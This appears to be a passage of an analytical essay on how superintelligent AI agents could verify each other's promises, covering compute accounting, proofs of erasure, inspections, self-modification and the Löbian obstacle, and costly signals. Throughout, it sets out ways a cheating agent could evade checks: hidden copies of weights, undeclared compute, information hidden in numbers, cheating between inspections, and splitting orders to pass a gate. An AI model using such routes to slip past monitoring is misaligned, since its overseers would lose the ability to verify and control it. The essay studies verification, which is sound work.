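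They point out that this asymmetry affects all kinds of verification. A state can show that it has an AI capability by using it, but it can't easily show that it lacks it. Similarly, it is easier to show inspectors a site that exists than to convince them that there is no other site.

The problem is more manageable because computing power is finite. The more of a known stock of chips inspectors can account for, the less computing power remains for anything undeclared. But Harack and colleagues add that secretly made chips would make this calculation misleading. So A has to know B's total computing power, not just how B uses the part it has declared.

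### Absorbing spare computing power

One proposal is to keep B too busy to run anything else. A gives B puzzles that take a lot of computing to solve but very little to check. For example, B might have to find a text whose hash starts with 40 zero bits. This takes about a trillion attempts on average, and A can check the answer by computing one hash.

Suppose B declares a computing capacity of 100 units, and the verified agent needs 20. A sends enough puzzles to use up the other 80. If B solves them all on time while the verified agent runs normally, B has no capacity left for a hidden agent. But if B's true capacity is 110, it has 10 units to spare, enough for a hidden agent half the size of the verified one.

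A 10% error in A's estimate leaves room for such a large hidden agent because the verified agent uses only a fifth of B's capacity. To keep any hidden agent below 1% of the verified one's size, A would have to know B's capacity to within 0.2 units. Having B solve puzzles can't establish this, because A needs an upper limit on B's computing power and puzzles prove only a minimum.

B can also free up capacity by working more efficiently than A expects.

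| What A doesn't know | Units free for a hidden agent | Size relative to the verified agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: B's declaration is accurate | 0 | 0% |
| B's capacity is 110 | 10 | 50% |
| B solves puzzles 10% faster than A thinks possible | 7.3 | 36% |
| B solves puzzles twice as fast | 40 | 200% |
| B can run the verified agent on 10 units | 10 | 50% |
| B's capacity is 110 and it solves puzzles twice as fast | 50 | 250% |

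Faster methods are a serious concern because a superintelligent B might discover an algorithm that A has missed. B could also use specialised hardware. Bitcoin mining chips compute hashes far more efficiently than general-purpose chips, so B could solve hash puzzles on cheap mining chips and keep all its AI chips free. A would do better to choose puzzles that consist of the same operations as running a neural network.

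An ally could also solve the puzzles for B. Short deadlines limit how far away the ally can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If B has to reply within a thousandth of a second, the ally can't be more than about 150 kilometres from B. But the puzzles must then be small, and A's own equipment has to be close to B.

The puzzles are also wasteful. B can afford to lose two thirds of its earnings, but using 80% of its capacity on puzzles would cost it more than that. So the method would suit a short negotiation better than a lasting treaty, and B could start another program as soon as the puzzles stopped.

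Some betrayals also require little computing. A short script that orders a warship on a given date would fit into a tiny fraction of one unit. Accounting for computing power limits how large a hidden agent can be, so it works best for promises about activities that need a lot of computing, such as a promise not to train a more powerful AI.

### Hidden copies in storage

A copy of an agent that isn't running uses no computing power, only storage, which is cheap and compact. At four bits each, the trillion weights of a model like Kimi K2 take up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. B could let A verify every running program, then later start a different agent from such a card.

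If B promises to delete such a copy, A could ask for a proof of erasure, an idea that Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed in 2010 for small devices:

1. A sends B enough random data to fill all of B's memory.
2. B stores the data, overwriting whatever was there.
3. A sends a new random key, and B has to reply quickly with a hash of the key and all the stored data.

Random data can't be compressed, so B can't shrink it to make room for its old program. And because B learns the key only at the end, it can't compute the hash in advance and discard the data. If B answers correctly, it must have filled as much memory as the data takes up.

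A proof of space serves a similar purpose but requires A to send much less data. B fills its storage with a large file that takes a long time to compute, and A asks for randomly chosen pieces of it by a short deadline. If B had deleted the file, it couldn't recompute the pieces in time.

Both methods have the same gap as the puzzles. They show that B has filled at least 1,000 gigabytes, for instance, but if B really has 1,500, it can keep a complete copy of the trillion-weight model in the other 500. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to show credibly that nobody has copied a piece of data.

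Quantum physics allows an exception. Someone who receives a secret encoded in quantum particles can't copy it perfectly, and in 2020 Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam showed how the recipient can prove they destroyed it without reading it. But this works only for data encoded this way from the start. B's weights are ordinary data, which B may already have copied.

### What physical inspection can establish

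If A can't learn B's total resources from a distance, it can send inspectors. Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic about inspecting a data centre that B has declared. They argue that B can show the data centre contains certain hardware and no other, using methods that arms-control inspectors have long used for buildings and equipment. Inspectors check the building against its plans and the machines against a list, seal the equipment so that tampering leaves marks, and watch every entrance. After that, cameras and other sensors can do most of the monitoring, with occasional visits. Inspectors can also measure total power use to estimate roughly how much computing is going on.

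The inspectors can also control what goes in and out. Special network equipment can record a commitment to every message that crosses the boundary, so that B can't later deny or alter what it sent. But Harack and colleagues warn that inspectors may see every message without understanding it. B could hide information in the last digits of numbers, which normally look like noise. Small transmitters are also getting easier to hide, and a drone could carry one into the building.

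To reduce such risks, Harack and colleagues suggest measuring power, heat, sound and network traffic with separate devices, each with its own root of trust, so B would have to fool all of them consistently. Each new sensor could also reveal something B wants to keep secret, so both sides would have to agree on what the sensors may record.

The larger difficulty is finding data centres that B hasn't declared. Satellites and spies can look for power lines, cooling systems and construction work. Inspectors can also monitor the few factories that currently make advanced chips. Harack and colleagues think that with a few years of serious effort, states could verify rules about AI in data centres, even if small data centres could train powerful systems together. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons and other mobile devices, partly because armed forces don't want anyone to know where their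 chips are.

They wrote about present-day states, which would find it hard to build an advanced chip factory in secret. A superintelligence might find it much easier, particularly if it had access to remote places or better manufacturing methods. A might then have to estimate B's computing capacity from its power use, which requires some knowledge of B's technology. If B's chips are 10% more efficient than A believes, a power supply that A thinks can support 100 units of computing can support 110.

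### Giving power only to the verified program

A may not need to know everything B runs if it can verify one program and no other program can take the forbidden action. Suppose the shipyards' machinery accepts only orders signed with a certain key, and the verified program created that key inside attested hardware and never releases it. B could then run other programs too, but no ship could be ordered without the verified program's approval.

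A still has to verify that nobody can bypass the lock, that the key exists nowhere else, and that B has no other shipyards. But shipyards are much larger than computers and easier to find. Harack and colleagues also favour agreements about the resources that power comes from, such as coal and steel, rather than tanks.

This approach is of little use when the forbidden act requires nothing scarce or visible. Harack and colleagues note that states can develop and stockpile cyberweapons in secret, which makes reliable agreements about producing them infeasible. Similarly, a promise not to write a certain piece of software, or not to manipulate A's allies, can't be enforced by locking a physical facility such as a shipyard.

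### Arrangements made before the inspection

B may also have made arrangements outside itself before A arrives, and no inspection of B would reveal them. For example, it could have paid a foreign company to deliver warships in two years, or left software on someone else's machines, and then deleted its memory of doing so. B could then honestly say that it knows of no plan for war.

In *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä acknowledges that an agent can be entirely truthful about its future behaviour yet omit processes it started earlier that are now separate from it. Leskelä considers it impossibly strict for one agent to demand that another disclose everything relevant before they make a deal, because even tiny differences between their beliefs could matter in ways that nobody can predict or has the resources to map out.

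A narrower demand is more realistic. B could promise to disclose any arrangement that might produce a warship, and A could check B's disclosures against evidence B doesn't control, such as other parties' payment records, shipments of steel, and the order books of foreign shipyards. Large arrangements would probably show up in this evidence, but a few lines of software on a stranger's computer might not. To find that software, A would have to search machines that B has never owned.

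## Change after the inspection

Suppose A inspects B and correctly concludes that B's program keeps the promise to build no warships, that B really runs that program, and that nothing else acts for B. These conclusions describe B only on the day of the inspection. If the promise is meant to last a century, A also needs a reason to believe that whatever acts in B's place later will keep it.

### Three ways an agent can change

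B can rewrite itself. This is a deliberate act at a definite time, and attestation would show A that the hash no longer matches.

B can also drift as it learns. If its weights shift a little every day, each change may be too small to look suspicious. Suppose A checks each morning that B's responses differ from the previous day's in at most 0.1% of situations. After a year, B could have passed every check and still differ in 36.5% of situations from the agent that A inspected. A should therefore compare each new version with the one it inspected.

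An agent can learn without changing its weights. If B keeps notes, its behaviour can change with them while the hash of its weights stays the same. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) treats an agent's memory as part of what it observes. If A treats B's notes this way, a proof that B keeps its promise has to hold whatever the notes contain.

Finally, B can build a successor without changing its own program, so B would still pass every later inspection. A promise about B's own actions covers this case only if it also forbids B from building, paying or instructing another agent to do what B may not do.

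### Inspecting the rule of change

A can't inspect every future version of B, but it can inspect the rule by which each version produces the next. Let Φ(*x*) be the version that follows version *x*. A needs to establish that B's present version keeps the promise and that whenever a version *x* keeps it, Φ(*x*) does too. Every later version then keeps it. Since B's learning depends on its experience, the second condition must hold for every experience B could have. Keeping the promise must also include changing only by this rule, because otherwise a version that keeps the promise could switch to a different rule.

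Changes after the inspection are easy to handle when a gate blocks orders for warships. If training can alter the network behind the gate but not the gate itself, every new version blocks the orders for the same reason as the last.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that no lasting guarantee is possible for an agent that keeps changing. He proves that for some rules of change, no algorithm can tell for every agent whether the next change will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. The theorem is correct, but the hard cases in his proof are agents whose present safety is unknown. Yet he concludes that even if A knows the present version is safe, no algorithm can tell whether the next one will be.

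That doesn't follow. In his own example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the change removes the program's answers for every input except 0. No program is safe after this change, so an algorithm that always predicts "safety will be lost" is right about every program that was safe before it.

A different example does support his conclusion. Suppose B is safe today and stores the text of a program M, which it never runs. Its rule of change turns it into the agent from the halting-problem argument, which runs M at night and defects if M ever halts. A knows B is safe now, but no method can tell for every M whether the next version will be safe. So some rules of change are impossible to check in general, but B can choose another rule.

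Gumbau Mezquita also claims that only an agent whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. The gate is a counterexample, because the network behind it can keep changing forever, yet A can still prove that no order gets through.

This works only if the gate stays fixed. Perrier (2026) observes in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that several designs for self-modifying systems hold part of themselves fixed. One is the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. The background it uses for these proofs stays fixed. Systems in the style of the more recent Darwin Gödel Machine don't change the benchmarks they use to score new versions.

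Perrier considers an agent that can also change the tests by which it recognises itself. In his algebraic model, updating and then testing can give a different result from testing and then updating. When this happens to B, any description of itself that it builds from the tests will usually change with the updates too, unless the differences cancel. B could then keep passing its own test while becoming something A would not have approved. A can guard against this by keeping its own copy of the test.

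### Predicting a more capable successor

A looser rule would let B choose any successor, as long as B can show that the successor will keep the promise. B can't show this by predicting everything a more capable successor will do. If it could, it could take the same actions itself and would already be as capable.

In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. *Vingean reflection*, an online article on the same problem, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe it was trying to win.

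This example is easier than B's problem in two ways. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its search themselves, whereas B might have trained its successor and be unable to read it. A promise also depends on which moves a player will refuse to make, and we can't infer that from knowing that the player is trying to win.

In the theory, B reasons that the successor will prove any action safe before taking it, without reasoning about particular actions. B then has to infer that an action is safe from the fact that the successor has a proof that it is safe.

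### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, showed that B can't take this step in the simplest setup, where the successor uses the same proof system. (A "tiling" agent approves building agents very similar to itself, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.) Let T be this shared proof system, and let □φ again mean that φ has a proof.

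1. The successor takes an action *a* only if it has found a proof in T that *a* is safe. B can see this from the successor's code.
2. So if the successor takes *a*, then □(*a* is safe).
3. To approve the successor, B has to prove in T that every action it takes will be safe. B doesn't know which proofs the successor will find, so it needs "□(*a* is safe) → *a* is safe" for every action *a*.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a given action only if T already proves that the action is safe.
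5. One possible action is to order a warship. T would have to prove that ordering a warship is safe. If T proves only true statements, it doesn't prove this, so B can't approve the successor.

The successor may be perfectly safe, and anyone who trusts T can see that it is. B just can't prove this within T.

B can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be ordinary set theory, and let T₁ be T₀ with added axioms to the effect that whatever T₀ proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can take step 3 for a successor that uses T₀. If T₂ is built from T₁ in the same way, an agent that uses T₂ can take step 3 for a successor that uses T₁, and so on. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) considers an agent that starts with T₇. It can justify only seven rewrites, each into a version that can prove less than the one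 before.

Two separate agents face the same obstacle. If A and B both use T, A can't prove that everything B proves in future will be true. A could adopt a stronger system than B's, but for mutual verification B would also need a stronger system than A's. If each system could prove that the other is trustworthy, each could also prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed a consistent system of this kind can't do. A can still check each step of any proof that B hands over, so the obstacle only affects whether A can trust proofs it hasn't seen.

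The post *Escaping the Loebian Obstacle* objects that an agent has to trust its logic anyway and can hold that belief outside the logic. The agent could then accept a proof from any source. One reply was that the logic and the added belief together form a new system, which justifies trust in the old one but still not in itself.

For a promise of restraint, the obstacle is worse for B than for A, because if B can't approve any successor, it stays as it was when A inspected it.

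### Trusting successors too much

If B's successors use the same formal system as B, giving B an axiom that their proofs are true would make that system inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show that the problem also arises outside formal logic, using an example in which an agent has to make sure that somebody eventually presses a button.

Suppose instead that B has promised to scrap its existing fleet but hasn't set a date. B reasons that if it doesn't scrap the fleet today, tomorrow it will either do so or have found a proof that the fleet will be scrapped later. Either way the fleet will be scrapped, so B can leave it for now. B reasons the same way every day and never scraps the fleet.

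Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that relies on ordinary set theory avoids the paradox because it can't prove that its own reasoning tomorrow will be sound. If its default is to scrap the fleet today, it scraps the fleet today. A can also avoid the paradox by putting a date in the promise.

### Ways round the obstacle

Benja Fallenstein proposed a method called parametric polymorphism, which lets every generation use the same proof system. The system has a symbol K for an unspecified whole number. Its extra axiom is that if K is greater than 0 and the system proves a statement about K, then that statement is true of K − 1.

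Suppose each version acts only on a proof that no warship will result within the next K steps. If K is 0, B has nothing to prove. Otherwise, B proves that its own next step is harmless, and the successor's proof guarantees K − 1 harmless steps after that, for K in total. The argument works for any K, so the promise holds for as many steps as A likes.

This suits promises never to do something, but it is less useful for promises to do something eventually, because B can't prove that K is large enough to leave the job to a successor. Fallenstein also constructed an endless sequence of sound proof systems, each of which can prove that the next is consistent. This approach is also limited to certain claims, such as "at no time does the AI destroy the world", where a computer could check what has happened up to any given time. The ban on warships has this form if the agents can define it precisely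 enough.

Another approach is to use probabilities instead of proofs. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. That year, Paul Christiano and others described a system that can reason about its own probabilities as long as it doesn't know them with perfect precision. But Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox affects this system in almost the same form, and Demski and colleagues add that running it isn't computationally feasible.

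Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, does come with an algorithm, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted and improves them the longer it runs. The probabilities work like prices in a betting market, and are meant to be ones that no easily computed betting strategy can exploit without limit. A logical inductor can also assign reasonable probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, but its early probabilities can be almost anything. Demski and others tried to build a suitable decision rule on top of it, but this did not lead to a proof that the resulting agent would trust its successors.

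Demski and colleagues do prove that a more idealised agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. This agent knows that its later versions will use the same decision rule but doesn't know what they will choose. The proof also makes the strong assumptions that each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation and that the agent knows in advance how good its best future choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

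These problems may not matter in practice, since today's AI systems don't choose actions by searching for proofs. According to a review on the website of the funder Open Philanthropy, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Fallenstein and Soares worked, believes that whatever obstructs proofs will also obstruct practical reasoners. The procrastination paradox returns in Christiano's system, which is some evidence for this view, but it is only one case.

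### Does an agent want to keep its goals?

B may have no way to be confident in its successors, but Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that most agents will at least want successors that share their goals. An agent judges a proposed change by the goals it has now. An agent that loves books, for example, will resist a change that would make it enjoy burning them, because it can foresee that it would then burn its books.

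So if B wants peace today, A has some reason to expect B to try to keep wanting peace. But B will succeed only if it notices when its goals are drifting and knows how to give a successor the same goal. Omohundro also allowed for exceptions. For example, an agent might make itself vengeful to deter attacks.

His argument gives much less reason to expect a promise to last when it conflicts with the agent's goal. Suppose B only wants the highest payoff it can get and has promised to cooperate. Once A is committed to cooperating, B gets 3 by keeping the promise, while a successor that hadn't made the promise could get 5 by defecting. B's goal then gives it a reason to build that successor.

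Whether B would do so depends on how it makes decisions. Demski and colleagues discuss a case in which someone who can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $10. If it lands tails, they give you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who would pay on heads is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that considers only what happens from then on will refuse.

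An agent that follows updateless decision theory does what it would have wanted to commit to before the toss, so it pays. If B reasons like this, it has no need for a successor that would break its promise, as long as A's cooperation depended on B being the kind of agent that keeps the promise. A would also have to verify that B makes decisions this way and will continue to.

### Freezing the agent

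The most direct remedy is for B to stop changing while the promise lasts. A can then rely on its original inspection and use attestation to check that the program hasn't changed. The freeze must also cover B's notes, unless A has proved that B will keep the promise whatever they contain. It must also prevent B from building successors.

A frozen agent can't correct its mistakes or adapt to new dangers, and it falls behind agents that continue to learn. Suppose a frozen B gets 3 a month from the deal. Without the deal, it would get 1 in the first month and could raise this by 10% a month by improving itself. After 12 months, it could be getting 3.14 a month on its own, so it would rather leave the deal. Freezing the whole agent is therefore better suited to short agreements, or to agents with a narrow job that hardly changes.

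### Inspecting again at intervals

B could keep changing and let A inspect it periodically. Suppose A inspects B on the first of every month, and B needs one day to exploit a change that A hasn't noticed. B can rewrite itself on the 2nd, defect and get its payoff of 5, then restore the old program on the 3rd. Even if A's inspections are perfect, A finds an honest agent every time, so monthly inspections don't deter B from defecting between them.

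Surprise inspections may not help either. If A inspects B once on a random day of each month, B can wait until after that month's inspection to cheat. To prevent this, A has to make an inspection equally likely at every moment, regardless of when the last one was. If there are *r* inspections a day on average and B needs *d* days to profit from cheating, the chance of at least one inspection during those days is 1 − e^(−*rd*). The table shows the results for *d* = 1, assuming that any inspection during that day exposes B before it profits.

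| Inspections | Detection rate | B's average payoff from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly, on a known date | 0 | 5 |
| At random, every 30 days on average | 0.03 | 4.87 |
| At random, every 2 days on average | 0.39 | 3.43 |
| At random, once a day on average | 0.63 | 2.47 |
| Every 12 hours, at known times | 1 | 1 |

Honesty is worth 3 to B, so A has to make random inspections at least every 1.4 days on average. If a betrayal is worth 1,000, A needs just over six inspections a day. A fixed schedule works better once the gaps between inspections are shorter than the time B needs to betray A. But a superintelligent B might need only a second, and A would then have to monitor it almost continuously.

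Inspections also take time. Gumbau Mezquita points out that if B starts to run a new version before A has finished checking it, an unverified agent acts in the meantime. He proposes that B halt after each change until the check is complete. B could avoid the interruption by running the old version while A examines the new one, but if an inspection takes a week, each improvement would then take effect at least a week late.

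Small chances of error also add up over many versions. If A is 99.9% sure of each new version and the errors are independent, the chance that the first 1,000 versions are all safe is 37%. Gumbau Mezquita also describes a sequence of agents in which every agent passes its test but none is safe. Each version behaves well on the inputs in its test and badly on all others. B could build such a sequence only if it knew A's tests in advance, so A should choose them at random after each change.

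### A fixed component that approves every change

A third option is to freeze only a small part of B and give it control over changes to the rest. Fallenstein and Soares describe such a design. As in Melo and colleagues' system, an untrusted component makes suggestions, and the agent falls back on a default if a check fails. Here the component has to supply a proof that its suggestion is at least as good as the default, such as doing nothing, and a proof checker examines the proof. The design treats a change to the agent's own code like any other action.

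Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, likewise argues that it is possible to prove properties of a self-modifying system if its changes to itself must carry proofs. She sees progress in verification and in large language models as a reason to revisit the idea.

To enforce B's promise, the fixed checker could approve any change that provably leaves the gate in place and gives no other program access to the shipyards. B could then replace its whole network without proving anything about how the new one reasons. The Löbian obstacle would return only if B wanted to replace the checker itself with an equally strong one and B had to trust the new checker's future approvals.

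Gumbau Mezquita objects that only another general intelligence could supervise an agent like B. That supervisor would also change and need a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. This is a serious problem for a supervisor that has to understand everything B does. A proof checker can stay fixed and doesn't have to understand B, so it avoids this regress.

This remedy lets B adapt much more than a complete freeze would, but B still has to forgo any improvement it can't prove acceptable. B also can't improve the checker or the logic it uses. If somebody finds a soundness bug, as people have in both Rocq and Lean, B needs a way to repair the checker, and A has to make sure B can't use the repair to weaken the checker.

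The component is also useless if B can get around it. In *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä doubts that an agent's reasoning separates cleanly into parts, because the agent might find underhanded uses for parts that look trustworthy. For example, B's network could learn to split an order for a warship into a hundred smaller orders that each pass the gate.

A fixed rule can also become outdated even if B obeys it. A gate that recognises today's warships might let through whatever replaces them in fifty years. The agents could allow updates to the gate's definition of a warship, but then A would have to check each update as carefully as it checked the original gate.

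## Costly signals of honesty

All the methods described so far require A to examine something about B, such as its code, behaviour or machines. If A can't do this well enough, B might still prove its good faith by doing something that would be worthwhile only for an honest agent. Economists call this a separating signal, because it reveals which kind of agent B is.

### What a signal has to cost

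*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out the idea for employers who can't tell how productive workers are before hiring them. In its example, some workers produce 1 and others 2. They can all buy education, which doesn't make them more productive. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2.

Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to everybody else. Reaching *y*\* costs a less productive worker *y*\* and a more productive worker *y*\*/2. Both would gain 1 from the higher wage, so the education isn't worth buying for the less productive worker if *y*\* is above 1, and is worth buying for the more productive worker if *y*\* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups and confirms the employers' expectations. If education cost everybody the same, both groups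 would buy the same amount and employers would learn nothing from it.

Even the productive workers can lose from this. With a threshold of 1.2, they spend 0.6 on education and keep 1.4. If three quarters of workers are productive and employers ignore education, everyone earns the average of 1.75.

The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that ornaments such as the peacock's train demonstrate a male's quality because they make it harder for him to survive. Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, put this "handicap principle" into mathematical form. In one of his examples, a male of quality *q* who advertises at level *a* survives with probability *qᵃ*. Raising *a* from 1 to 3 cuts the survival chance from 0.9 to 0.73 for a male with *q* = 0.9, but from 0.3 to 0.03 for a male with *q* = 0.3. Grafen proves that in a stable system of this kind, signals are honest and costly, and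 extra advertising harms worse males more, relative to what they would gain from it.

Other biologists reject the idea that honesty requires waste. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) shows that the cost of honest signals can be zero or even negative. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) concludes that signals stay honest because cheating is costly, whatever the cost of honest signalling. So an honest B might be able to signal at no cost, as long as imitating it would be very costly for a cheat.

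We can use the standard payoffs to work out how much more a signal must cost a cheat than an honest agent. If A doesn't trust B, each gets P = 1. Being trusted raises an honest agent's payoff to R = 3, so it will accept a cost of at most R − P = 2 for a signal that wins A's trust. Being trusted raises a cheat's payoff to T = 5, so a cheat will accept a cost of up to T − P = 4. The signal must therefore cost an honest agent at most 2 and a cheat at least 4. If T is 1,000 instead, a cheat will accept a cost of up to 999, so the signal must cost a cheat at least about 500 times as much as it costs an honest agent.

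This condition is harder to meet than Spence's. In his model, both groups of workers gain the same amount by passing as productive, so a modest difference in signaling costs can separate them. In B's case, a cheat gains more from being trusted than an honest agent does.

B therefore can't prove its honesty by destroying resources that any agent would value equally, because a cheat would be willing to destroy more than an honest agent would. Zahavi thought that waste is convincing because it proves that "one has enough assets to waste" (quoted by Számadó and colleagues). Waste would thus show A that B is rich, which is not reassuring if B might be hostile.

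Burning resources could help if A can also inspect B. Suppose an inspection exposes a cheat with probability 0.6. An agent that will cheat regardless then gains 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 on average by applying for a deal, so an entry fee between 1.6 and 2 deters it while still leaving honest agents with a gain. But if a betrayal is worth 1,000, no such fee exists unless the detection rate is at least 0.998, at which point inspection alone would deter cheating.

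### Giving up weapons

B needs to find an action that would hurt a cheat much more than an honest agent, and scrapping its warships is an obvious candidate. An agent that wants peace loses only the fleet's defensive value, while one that plans an attack loses the means to carry it out. If the fleet's protection against others is worth 1 to an honest B, the loss is well within the limit of 2.

B could also make war more damaging to itself. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) quotes the American air force general Carl Spaatz, who thought one of the best indicators of the Soviet Union's intentions could be whether it was building shelters for its civilians. Shelters do little to help a country win a war, but they reduce its losses in one. By the same logic, an agent that leaves its own computers exposed to retaliation has less reason to start a war.

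Disarmament works even if A learns nothing about B's goals, because even a hostile agent can't attack without weapons. But A has to know that B has no other fleet and can't quickly build one, which brings back the problem of proving that something doesn't exist. Giving up general reserves, such as energy or computing power, is less informative, because peaceful and hostile agents can both use them, and a B with large hidden reserves would hardly notice the loss.

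Disarming first is also dangerous for an honest agent. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* points out that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, no one-sided, unconditional commitment leads to mutual cooperation. The agents would therefore have to disarm together, or in steps small enough that neither gains much by stopping partway.

### Collateral

B could instead hand over a valuable deposit that it gets back only if it keeps its promise. An honest agent loses only the use of the deposit for a while, but a cheat loses all of it. The deposit must be worth at least 4 to deter determined cheats, or at least 999 if a betrayal is worth 1,000. An honest agent can spend at most 2 on the signal, so it can deposit 999 only if it loses less than about 0.2% of that value by going without it. If a betrayal would win B the whole world, B has nothing valuable enough to deposit.

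Quek calls costs that a sender pays now but can recover later by following through "reducible costs". In 2017, he tested how people judge them in experiments with 1,707 American adults, who read about a country threatening war over territory and rated how likely it was to carry out the threat. When the country would recover its costs by following through, even a small cost made the threat more credible than a threat that cost nothing. Costs that it could never recover, or would pay only if it backed down, made a difference only when they were high. This suggests that a modest deposit can make a commitment more credible to people, but a superintelligent A would presumably calculate whether the deposit exceeds what a cheat stands to gain.

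Agents with no common enforcer also have to decide who holds the deposit. If A holds it, A can keep it and claim that B broke the promise. A would have less reason to do so if the deposit were useless to everyone but B, like a hostage. For example, B might lock some of its facilities and give A the only key, in a form that A can destroy but can't use. A could still threaten to destroy the key unless B meets its demands. B also loses nothing if its betrayal destroys A or makes B strong enough to take the key back. The deposit then needs a holder that both agents trust and that would survive the betrayal.

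### Tying one's hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make their threats and commitments credible. They can sink costs by doing something expensive up front, such as mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by making it harmful to themselves to back down later, for example by making a public threat that voters will punish them for abandoning. In the model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though the ability to do so creates a greater risk of war.

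Sinking costs can make a threat credible because a leader who cares about a territory gains more by getting it than one who is bluffing. With promises of peace, the bluffer gains more from being believed, so B can't use sunk costs in the same way. Tying hands, which means accepting a penalty for breaking the promise, is more promising because an honest agent loses nothing and a cheat incurs the full penalty. A can then make the ratio between their losses as large as it likes.

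A superintelligence may have no voters to punish it, but it could build a device that destroys its own data centres if a warship leaves its shipyards. The device must be unlikely to fire by mistake. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* mentions that weather anomalies have led to near-launches of nuclear weapons.

Suppose the device destroys something worth *L*. It fires with probability *f* if B is honest and *d* if B betrays A. An honest agent can accept an expected loss *fL* of at most 2. If a betrayal is worth 1,000, a cheat's expected loss *dL* must be at least 999. The device therefore has to be about 500 times as likely to fire after a betrayal as after honest behaviour. Even if it never misses a betrayal, it must fire by mistake in no more than about one honest deal in 500.

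A also has to verify that the device works and that B can't disable it or move its data centres first. This still requires an inspection, though it may be easier than reading all of B because the device can be simple.

B could also commit itself by letting somebody else act for it. Leskelä gives the example of a company whose manager is responsible only for keeping it in the market, whatever happens to its profits. Rivals can then expect the manager to fight for the market even when the owners would rather give way. Similarly, B could hand its fleet to a delegate that values peace above everything else. But A would have to verify the delegate's goal and make sure that B couldn't recall the delegate, which may be no easier than verifying B.

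### Making oneself legible

An honest B could redesign itself so that A can read it, losing only some capability and some secrets. A dishonest B that did this would expose itself and gain nothing from the deal. Legibility is therefore a separating signal if the inspection works and the honest agent's losses total less than 2.

Economists have a well-known argument that this kind of disclosure will happen voluntarily. In 1981, Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods at no cost will do so, even without a law that requires it. The argument is known as unravelling. Suppose five agents would keep a promise with probabilities of 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%, and A offers better terms to agents it trusts more:

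1. If all five stay silent, A assumes the average, 50%.
2. The two best agents get better terms by showing what they are. The average of the other three is 25%.
3. The 50% agent now does better by showing itself, and the average of the last two falls to 12.5%.
4. The 25% agent does the same, so A knows that the one agent still silent will never keep its promise.

A therefore comes to read silence as guilt, and only the worst agent has nothing to gain by speaking.

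This depends on A offering slightly better terms to agents it trusts slightly more. If A only decides whether to deal, honest agents may have no reason to disclose anything. With the standard payoffs, A will deal with silent agents as long as at most two thirds of them are cheats, so cheats can hide among the honest agents. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) cites earlier work showing that discrete choices like this can prevent full unravelling. If A's payoff from a betrayal is −1,000, A turns silent agents away unless nearly all of them are honest. Honest agents therefore have the strongest reason to disclose when a betrayal would hurt A most.

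Unravelling can also fail when honest agents can't prove their honesty. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), it fails when nobody knows how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove that it has none. Suppose 90 of 100 agents are honest, but nine of these are neural networks too tangled to make themselves legible. If the other 81 disclose, the silent group consists of nine honest agents and ten cheats. A would still deal with this group at the standard payoffs. If a betrayal gave A −100, A would refuse, and the nine honest agents would lose their deals.

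Sellers can also lie. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* notes that the original results assume anti-fraud laws strong enough to keep sellers truthful. Agents without an enforcer have to rely on inspection instead. The unravelling argument fails if some honest agents can show only evidence that a dishonest agent could also show, which *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) calls partial verifiability. An undetectable backdoor creates this situation. Unravelling can push B to allow inspection, but it doesn't improve the inspection.

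*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure remains an equilibrium even when disclosure is costly, unless some agents would be worse off disclosing than letting others assume the worst about them. There may also be equilibria in which only some agents disclose.

However, how much disclosure hurts B depends partly on what A does with the information. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) gives the example of a buyer who can reveal how much a product is worth to them before the seller names a final price. If the buyer reveals the exact value, the seller can charge that amount and leave the buyer with no gain. A could likewise read B's code to find the worst terms B would accept, and offer only those. *Conditional Recall* (2025) observes that a promise not to exploit the information wouldn't be credible.

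### A record of kept promises

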